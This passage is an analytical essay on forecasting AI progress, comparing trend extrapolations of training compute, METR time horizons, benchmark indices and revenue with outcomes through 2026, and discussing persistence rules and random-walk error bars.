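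The forecasters had justified the accelerating curve by arguing that someone who can finish a one-month project needs few new skills to finish a two-month one, while going from one day to two requires more. METR's data also showed faster growth in 2024 and 2025. The critic replied that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for one particular curve, and that AI models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from than of short ones.

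Lifland accepted some of the criticism but still disagreed with the critic about method. He agreed to remove one argument from the write-up, and his updated version let the 10 percent figure vary. He also agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's output. A reader who had commented on a draft of the critique concluded that the model was a useful formal statement of its authors' beliefs, but would not persuade anyone who already rejected them.

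*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), the group's update, returns to effective compute but sets the target differently. Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, had kept Cotra's method for the final requirement, which relies on a guess about brains, and added the effect of automated research. The AI Futures model instead uses the time horizon, which is measured on AI systems, to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate coding, with an optional further gap.

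The new target still depends on how hard each further doubling of the horizon is. When one forum user set the model so that every doubling required the same increase in effective compute, the date for automated coding moved to 2042. Another objected that if later doublings need less ability, the horizon can grow faster without AI improving any faster, so that acceleration alone should not bring the date forward. One of the model's authors replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that AI could automate coding. That seems right if METR's tasks represent real coding work well, but the forecast then depends on that assumption too.

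### Is it better to extend one line?

Extending total effective compute as a single trend avoids some of these problems, because mistakes in dividing past growth among its sources don't affect the total. A chained model can lose this advantage when the forecaster estimates each part separately, especially if their judgement biases all the estimates in the same direction.

Extrapolating a single trend line also relies on hidden assumptions, such as that companies will keep raising their budgets. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit compute-based models with making such assumptions explicit, so that others can examine them. They also find that modest changes to the biological estimates in these models can shift the forecast by decades, and that nobody has shown that brain-level compute is enough for AGI. They think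 trend extrapolation starts from better data but can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Cotra's errors were much easier to correct because she made her model explicit. Critics could replace her rate of algorithmic progress without rebuilding the model, and Crox could report how each change moved the date. A bare estimate of "around 2050" would have given them no inputs to correct. But this is a better reason to publish the model than to trust its date. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* says the method's many assumptions make it less reliable, even though Karnofsky found it the most informative forecast available at the time.

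Sometimes it is more honest not to give a date. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* had to estimate in 2015 how large the market for carbon-fibre car parts would be in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. The commenter explained this to readers and, instead of a number, gave them a flowchart of possible developments with advice for each.

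A chained model can also help show where people disagree. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with those of superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. Cotra's model gives about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' expectations for hardware prices and spending. When researchers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75 percent. Hardware prices and spending can't explain the difference, so the superforecasters must disagree with some other part of the model, such as how much compute transformative AI requires or whether compute is enough at all.

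## Why do many forecasters still trust the trend line?

Forecasters who reject every chained model still need a forecast, and many expect the existing trend to continue. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb: project a trend about as far forward as it reaches back, then adjust for any causes you know of. METR's time horizons start with GPT-2 in 2019, so in 2026 the rule allows a projection to about 2033. Known causes include limits on AI spending set by the size of the world economy, which would slow the trend, and AI's help with research, which would speed it up.

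The best argument for trusting the trend line is that the alternatives have often done worse. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts, which used only past costs, were useful even though the trend clearly changed for several of their technologies. Experts who knew the details did not always do better. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three.

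People who study the causes of a trend also find it easier to see what is running out than what will replace it. AI analysts had this problem just before reasoning models appeared in 2024.

A coming slowdown is also hard to see in the data. A sigmoid far below its ceiling is almost an exponential, and the percentage by which it falls short of the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10 percent lower, which is too little to notice in measurements as noisy as METR's. If the curve started out doubling every seven months, it will go from a tenth of its ceiling to half in less than two years, and its growth rate will then be half what it was at the start.

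### Who owes an explanation?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential ends but objects that this doesn't show when it will end. He notes that the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, and official energy forecasters predicted the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued. His main example is the plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. New METR results contradicted that plateau within two weeks.

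Alexander thinks anyone who predicts that AI will stop short of some worrying level has two options. They can model the causes of progress, but then they should calculate things like data-centre growth and explain where earlier models went wrong. Or they can treat AI as a black box, but then they need a reason not to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has.

Forecasters can sometimes work out in advance where a trend will stop. Alexander describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. A good engineer could have calculated the limit of the last generation, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next one.

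*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that people who extend a trend line also need to explain why it would continue. If Tesla's growth in its fastest few years continued for long enough, the company would become the entire world economy. We don't expect that because we know what would prevent it, but a chart of AI revenue doesn't show whether anything similar will limit AI's growth.

Alexander's demand is fair to someone who is sure of a plateau, but someone who is unsure only needs to give a probability. A forecaster can also predict a plateau without claiming to know its date. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method for any technology that spreads along an S-curve. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90 percent range from 18,000 to 290,000.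 The top of the range is 16 times the bottom, even though the researchers had many earlier technologies to learn from.

### The persistence rule

Alexander's black-box forecast uses a rule often called Lindy's law, which the astrophysicist Richard Gott developed independently. Suppose that we are observing a trend at a random point in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is seven years old will end within two more years if its total life is less than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of its life has passed. The probability of that is

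1 − 7/9 = 2/9 = 22 percent

A trend that has lasted a years has a probability of a / (a + y) of lasting at least y more. By this rule, a seven-year-old trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years, and the 95 percent range for its remaining life runs from about two months to 273 years.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes some of Gott's successful predictions. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969 and predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 he gave 95 percent ranges for how much longer 44 plays then running in New York would stay open. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their ranges.

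These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the random-moment argument applies to something whose age we don't know. Once we know the age, the answer depends on how long such things usually last. In 1999 Caves found six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, but he declined. Caves would have won all six bets.

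When we know something's age, the rule is correct only if the probability density of total lifetimes, T, falls as 1/T², so that no lifetime is typical. Caves therefore recommends it only when we can't identify any relevant time scales. AI has several, including how long it takes to build a data centre and how long spending can grow faster than the economy.

Ord gives a justification that doesn't assume we are observing the trend at a random moment. Suppose that a trend has the same chance of ending every year, and that at the start every value of that chance from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low. After n years, the probability that it survives k more is (n + 1) / (n + k + 1). A trend that has lasted seven years therefore has a 20 percent chance of ending within the next two, which is close to Alexander's figure.

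The result changes if the yearly risk of the trend ending grows. If that risk rises in proportion to the trend's age, Ord's formulas give 1 − (7/9)², or 40 percent. If it rises exponentially, as the risk of death does when people age, the rule fails altogether. AI spending has been growing exponentially, much faster than the economy, so the risk to the trend may well be rising.

The starting date matters as much. Alexander counts from 2019, the usual start of the "scaling era", but he also says that the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed shape. Epoch AI's analysis puts the last change in METR's trend in October 2024, about 19 months before his essay. That raises the chance of another change within two years to 56 percent, though the change could be a further acceleration. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes rapid growth in training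 compute from 2010, and a 16-year-old trend would have only an 11 percent chance of ending within two years. Someone who knows nothing else about AI could reasonably start from the 22 percent implied by the 2019 date, but the other figures are about as easy to defend.

### Error bars from a random walk

The persistence rule gives the chance that a trend ends, but not how far it may drift while it lasts. For that, Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with a steady drift, μ:

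y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

The yearly shocks to cost are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the volatility. Each year starts from the cost where the previous year ended, so the effect of a bad year persists. An ordinary fitted line assumes that the cost soon returns to the line, which makes long forecasts look too certain.

A forecaster with m past yearly changes who looks t years ahead faces two kinds of error. Each future shock adds K² to the variance, for a total of K²t. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift by averaging the m past changes, and that average has a variance of K²/m. Over t years, the error in the drift is multiplied by t, and its variance by t². Adding the two parts gives

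variance of the forecast error = K² × (t + t²/m)

The two parts are equal when t equals m. Kokotajlo's rule therefore sets a sensible limit, because beyond that point our ignorance of the true slope matters more than future surprises.

METR's series from 2019 to 2025 contains about six yearly changes, and the time horizon doubled about every seven months, a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year. There are too few early models to measure the volatility well, so it has to be an assumption. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. That gives 0.92 for the time horizon. But it stretches their relationship, since the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of only 0.84. The table therefore also uses a lower assumed volatility of 0.5. It starts from a horizon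 of one hour in March 2025:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 80% range if K = 0.5 | 80% range if K = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 hours | 1.6 to 6.6 | 0.9 to 12 |
| 2 | 11 hours | 3.8 to 31 | 1.6 to 74 |
| 3 | 35 hours | 9 to 140 | 3 to 430 |
| 6 | 1,250 hours | 140 to 11,500 | 21 to 74,000 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the six-year range with the lower volatility runs from less than a month of work to almost six years. With the higher volatility, it runs from half a week to 37 years.

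Published extrapolations are often much more precise. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends the same seven-month doubling and concludes that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Ho and colleagues do give a range, forecasting a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028 with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Over three years, a random walk with K at 0.5 and six years of data would give about 2 to 136 weeks. The lower ends nearly agree, but the random walk allows for much faster progress.

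Even the wide ranges may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond's squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Adjusting for this would raise the table's ninefold error at six years to 23-fold. METR's figure of 14.5 hours for February 2026 is already above both one-year ranges, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

Supporters of extrapolation can answer that a large error in the level corresponds to a much smaller error in the date. On a trend that doubles every seven months, a ninefold error puts the date off by about 22 months. With the higher volatility, the six-year error is 59-fold, which puts the date off by about three and a half years. A forecast that close would still help a government or company decide how soon to prepare.

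### What wider ranges leave out

Forecasters can answer the objection that AI series are short fairly well by widening their ranges. If a series has three yearly changes instead of six, the variance of a six-year forecast rises from 12K² to 18K², which widens the range by about 22 percent on a logarithmic scale. But forecasters still have to know K, and a short series gives a poor estimate of K too.

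Survivorship bias is harder to correct. Moore's law became famous because it lasted, and nobody keeps a list of the trends that people noticed for a few years and then forgot. Farmer and Lafond's database already favoured technologies whose data were easy to find, and they then left out those that were not clearly improving. Error bars based on the remaining trends describe how much successful trends fluctuate. If one trend in five stalls and ends up outside its forecast range, ranges that should contain the outcome 80 percent of the time will do so only 64 percent of the time.

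A trend's survival is also evidence that it will last. Weak trends tend to fail early, so a trend that has lasted seven years is more likely to be durable than a new one. Ord's calculation is based on this process. Survival is weaker evidence when forecasters compare many measures of AI and then publicise the one with the straightest line.

Very old trends can break too. According to Grace (2020), the tallest human structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Egyptian pyramids reached 146.5 metres within about a century. Under the persistence rule, the probability of a break in that century would have been about 1.4 percent.

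Such cases don't show how common breaks are, because AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain a break. Whether a trend broke can also depend on the growth curve we expect. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps worth 10 to 100 years of progress if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none worth more than ten years if we expect hyperbolic growth.

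The hindcasts also tested the method on costs, whereas the table applies it to a capability. Widening the forecast range can account for some of the extra uncertainty. For example, the distortion that Costa found between two versions of METR's tasks would by itself change a six-year forecast about 4.5-fold. But a law firm still couldn't use a wider range of hours on METR's tasks to work out when AI could do the firm's work. INET Oxford, the institute where Farmer and Lafond work, plans to research how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve, which could provide some of the missing tests.

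A forecaster who knows of a limit should lower the central forecast, as Kokotajlo's rule recommends, instead of widening the range equally on both sides. If spending growth has to slow by 2030, for example, progress is more likely to fall below the old trend line than to rise above it.

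## How have extrapolations of AI trends fared since 2018?

A limit on spending has already ended one famous AI trend. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI did not say how long the trend would last, but thought that if it continued, it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the time.

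### The 2018 compute trend, extended to 2026

AlphaGo Zero used about 10^23 operations. From October 2017 to November 2026 is 109 months, so the trend implies

10^23 × 2^(109/3.4) ≈ 4.5 × 10^32

or 10^33 to the nearest order of magnitude. One of the largest runs with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the extrapolation is almost a million times too high. Companies keep most of these figures private, and someone may have done a larger run since. But even a run 20 times the size of Grok 4's would leave the forecast more than four orders of magnitude too high, and Kaplan puts most of the Claude models of 2026 below 10^26.

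Part of the error comes from starting the extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than the trend implied for 2017. A line fitted to all the models in the series would reach only about 10^31 operations in November 2026, which is still about 20,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

OpenAI's trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, had begun to fail by 2020. GPT-3 used about three times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier, while the trend implied a 550-fold increase. OpenAI had measured compute fairly carefully. According to its notes, which AI Impacts quotes, it estimated the operations each model actually performed, not the theoretical peak of the hardware. But better measurement of past models could not have shown whether companies would pay for much larger ones.

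### The argument from cost

Two months later, Carey (2018) questioned how long such growth could continue in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022), policy researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated when it could no longer continue.

In their 2022 report "AI and Compute," Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser estimated that 10^20 operations of training cost about $450 on Google's chips, and that GPT-3 therefore cost at least $1.65 million to train. If the growth in training compute that OpenAI reported in 2018 had continued, the largest model would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. The cost would have matched that of the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, by May 2023, and would exceed US GDP by June 2026.

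Cheaper chips would have moved the last date only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two. The supply of chips set a similar limit. By December 2025, one model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If Lohn and Musser had undercounted the chips tenfold, that date would have moved by only a year. The trend was so steep that their conclusion could hold despite large errors in its inputs.

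They correctly expected the trend to break by 2024 or 2025 at the latest, and correctly suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 was more than a factor of five below the trend line.

Their predictions about what would happen next were less accurate. They expected future progress to rely much more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute. They also thought traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Megatron-Turing, one of the largest models of 2021, ran on 4,480 chips, and developers have since used more than 100,000 for a single model. Algorithms improved quickly, but companies also kept buying compute. Growth in compute slowed from about 11.5-fold a year on OpenAI's trend to about fivefold, still far faster than Moore's law.

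The argument from cost was therefore good evidence that the old growth rate would end, but poor evidence about the new rate. A reader who concluded from the paper that scaling was nearly over would have been badly wrong by 2023, though Lohn and Musser had said that the slowdown would probably be gradual.

### The slower trends that replaced it

In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues studied a longer record and estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months (fourfold growth a year) since the rise of deep learning, compared with about every 20 months before. Epoch AI used this estimate for its own projections that year. Its current figure is fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

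The six-month estimate has done well so far. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models when it came out in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Extending the trend by 39 months, to the release of Grok 4, gives

2.5 × 10^24 × 2^(39/6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^26

which is a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. An error of about a factor of two is small for a 90-fold extrapolation, and no larger than the uncertainty in many estimates of private models.

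In 2022, Epoch AI was already asking when growth in training compute would fall back towards Moore's law, because budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. That is still true, but a forecast that the change would come by 2025 would have been less accurate than extending the trend. The same kind of argument was right about the 3.4-month doubling trend because the limit was only a few years away.

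### METR's time horizons

Forecasts of capability have mostly erred in the other direction. In March 2025, the best model had a 50 percent time horizon of about an hour. Forecasters could extend either the seven-month doubling time since 2019 or the four-month doubling time of the most recent models. November 2026 was 20 months away, so the two trends gave

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

1 hour × 2^(20/4) = 32 hours

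The best public models reached up to 27 hours in the tests by Kinniment and colleagues. The forecast from the long-run trend was therefore almost four times too low, and the one from the recent trend was about a fifth too high. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months on average. The rate METR now reports, a doubling about every 3.6 months, would have produced 47 hours if it had applied for the whole period.

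These comparisons assume that an hour on METR's new tasks means the same as an hour on its old ones. METR had to change the tasks because the best models were solving most of them. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger collection.

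The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how imprecise the measurements had become. METR first published a horizon of 14.5 hours, then revised it to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in its statistical method. METR (2026) says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but affected older models less. The revised estimate has a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains both the four-month trend's forecast for November and METR's actual result nine months later.

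The latest collection adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same length, 27 hours is too low by the old standard, and even the four-month trend may have underestimated progress.

METR's figures for how long the tasks take people could also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affected all tasks equally would not affect this comparison, because it would change the starting hour as well. The seven-month forecast would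 be right only if METR had overstated the new horizons nearly fourfold relative to the old ones. That is possible but unlikely, so we can be fairly confident that the long-run trend was too slow. It is much less certain whether the four-month trend was slightly too fast.

The long-run trend's failure is more striking because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a doubling took relatively little extra ability. Models crossed that stretch before March 2025. Later doublings came faster, even though they should have been harder.

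### Forecasters who adjusted the trend

Some forecasters tried to improve on the trend by reasoning about its causes. Early in 2025, there were good arguments for expecting a large jump, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and finishing training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, writes that this could have led to an eight-hour time horizon by August. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

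Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Extrapolating 15 months from GPT-5's horizon at the 2025 rate gives about 24 hours for November 2026, close to METR's 27 hours. The historical rate gives about 10 hours.

In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that on 14 January Cotra forecast 24 hours instead, because growth might have sped up, and gave an 80 percent chance that the result would be below about 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100.

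By METR's November figure, Cotra's January forecast looks good and her revision too high, but the figure can't settle which was better because it comes from new and partly different tasks. Her revised guess was for the sorts of tasks in METR's old collection, and she doubted that METR could make enough long ones to measure the result. She also thought that agents could already do some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person more than 100 hours.

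These forecasts cover only work that a program can easily score. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of 32 hours could therefore be nearly right for software and still mislead a company that wants to know when AI will choose its own research projects.

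### The index forecast

Ho and colleagues' 2025 forecast is easier to check because later scores cover many benchmarks. They forecast a slope of 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On their original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Those models' ECI scores are now 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points and the forecast is about 13 points a year.

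GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The trend implied that the best score thirteen months later would be about 164, or 162 to 167 using the interval for the slope. The best model in early September 2026 scored 166, so the forecast was about two points too low after a rise of 16. Single scores are uncertain by more than two points. Extending the pace from before the reasoning models, 7 or 8 points a year, would have given only 158.

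Ho and colleagues also gave a formula for converting a score on their original scale, C, into a time horizon. In minutes, it is

time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

The formula forecasts a time horizon of about 41 hours for November 2026 if the trend starts from GPT-5's release, or 28 hours if it starts from October 2025, when GPT-5's score was still about the best. It overestimates GPT-5's horizon by about a third, giving 3 hours instead of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Correcting for that lowers the forecasts to between 21 and 31 hours, which again agrees well with METR's figure.

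This is the best result for any of the capability forecasts here, but it covers little more than a year. The forecast period also began after the speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024, so Ho and colleagues could fit a line that already included some of the faster progress.

### Todd's scorecard

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders, the general public and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

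In March 2025, Todd projected where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026. He judges that about three of those projections were on track and three or four were too slow. Later that year, he joined a forecasting panel and gave formal predictions with ranges. Three results fell within his ranges, and the other two were much higher than he had expected.

The largest miss was on FrontierMath. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The faults that Epoch AI found in the first version of the test complicate the comparison, because no model could have scored 94 percent on it if 43 percent of its problems were unsound. But even if every faulty problem had counted as a failure, a model that solved 94 percent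 of the sound ones would have scored about 54 percent, well above Todd's forecast of 32 percent.

On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted that AI would score 23 percent by the end of 2026, but it reached 53 percent a year before then. He did better on METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Todd predicted six hours and thinks that was about right.

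He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points rather than odds. On a curve like the one behind the ECI, going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, since both roughly double the odds of success. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will therefore badly underestimate the next gain.

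Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million reward each. AI seems to have solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. No benchmark trend measured that gap, so extrapolating one could not have corrected his mistake.

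Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd counts $100 billion by July. In October, Axios reported that OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion, not the $70 billion reported earlier, which had counted sales through partners in full. Adding the $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic in September brings the total to $115 billion, so the superforecasters' estimate was still about a fifth too low. This total mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts partner sales in full. If Todd's July total also counted OpenAI's partner sales in full, revenue may have passed the superforecasters' estimate later than Todd suggests. The lower OpenAI figure also makes Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies look even less likely.

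Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It even underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026. Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he compares the scenario's time horizons with how AI performs on companies' own research tasks. Most items on Todd's scorecard are benchmark scores and sales, which both rose quickly. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now. The scorecard is strong evidence that people underestimated progress on tests, but it doesn't show that they underestimated AI's effects in general.

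### Did inputs or capabilities follow their trends better?

The table compares the main forecasts with the results. The third and fourth rows use the same result from METR's new tasks, and the revenue total is the adjusted one.

| Forecast | Span | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, doubling every 3.4 months | 2017 to 2026 | 10^33 operations | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, 2025) | Too high, almost a million-fold |
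| Largest training run, doubling every 6 months | 2022 to 2025 | 2.3 × 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26 | Too low, about twofold |
| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | March 2025 to November 2026 | 7 hours | Up to 27 hours | Too low, almost fourfold |
| Time horizon, doubling every 4 months | March 2025 to November 2026 | 32 hours | Up to 27 hours | Too high, by about a fifth |
| Best ECI score, from Ho and colleagues' slope | August 2025 to September 2026 | 164 | 166 | Too low, by 2 points |
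| FrontierMath, Todd's forecast | August 2025 to end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too low, by 62 points |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, superforecasters | To end of 2026 | $90 billion | About $115 billion | Too low, by about a fifth |

The forecasts cover different spans, so comparing growth rates is fairer than comparing the errors in the last column. The oldest compute forecast has by far the largest error there, but it also covers the longest span, and a small error in a growth rate becomes enormous after nine years. Measured by growth rate, the compute and time-horizon forecasts were off by similar factors. On OpenAI's trend, compute would have reached Grok 4's level 42 months after AlphaGo Zero. It took 93 months, so compute grew a little under half as fast as predicted. On the seven-month trend, time horizons would have reached 27 hours after 33 months. They took 20 months,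 so they grew about 1.7 times as fast as predicted.

Since 2022, inputs have grown more steadily than capabilities. Estimates of growth in training compute have risen only from fourfold to fivefold a year. Growth in time horizons, by Greenblatt's figures and METR's latest one, rose from about 3.3-fold a year historically to 3.9-fold in 2024, 6.5-fold in 2025 and about tenfold by late 2026. A forecaster who had known exactly how training compute would grow would therefore still have underestimated time horizons, unless they also expected more progress from each unit of compute. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast went wrong in much the same way, since its largest error was about algorithmic progress.

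Capability trends did well when the forecaster used recent data and looked only one or two years ahead. The four-month time-horizon trend and the ECI slope were both accurate under those conditions, while forecasts that blended them with older, slower trends mostly were not. But anyone who applied the same rule to compute in 2018 would have chosen the 3.4-month trend, which was also recent and very steep. Continuing that trend would have cost more than the output of the American economy within a decade, a problem Carey could see within two months.
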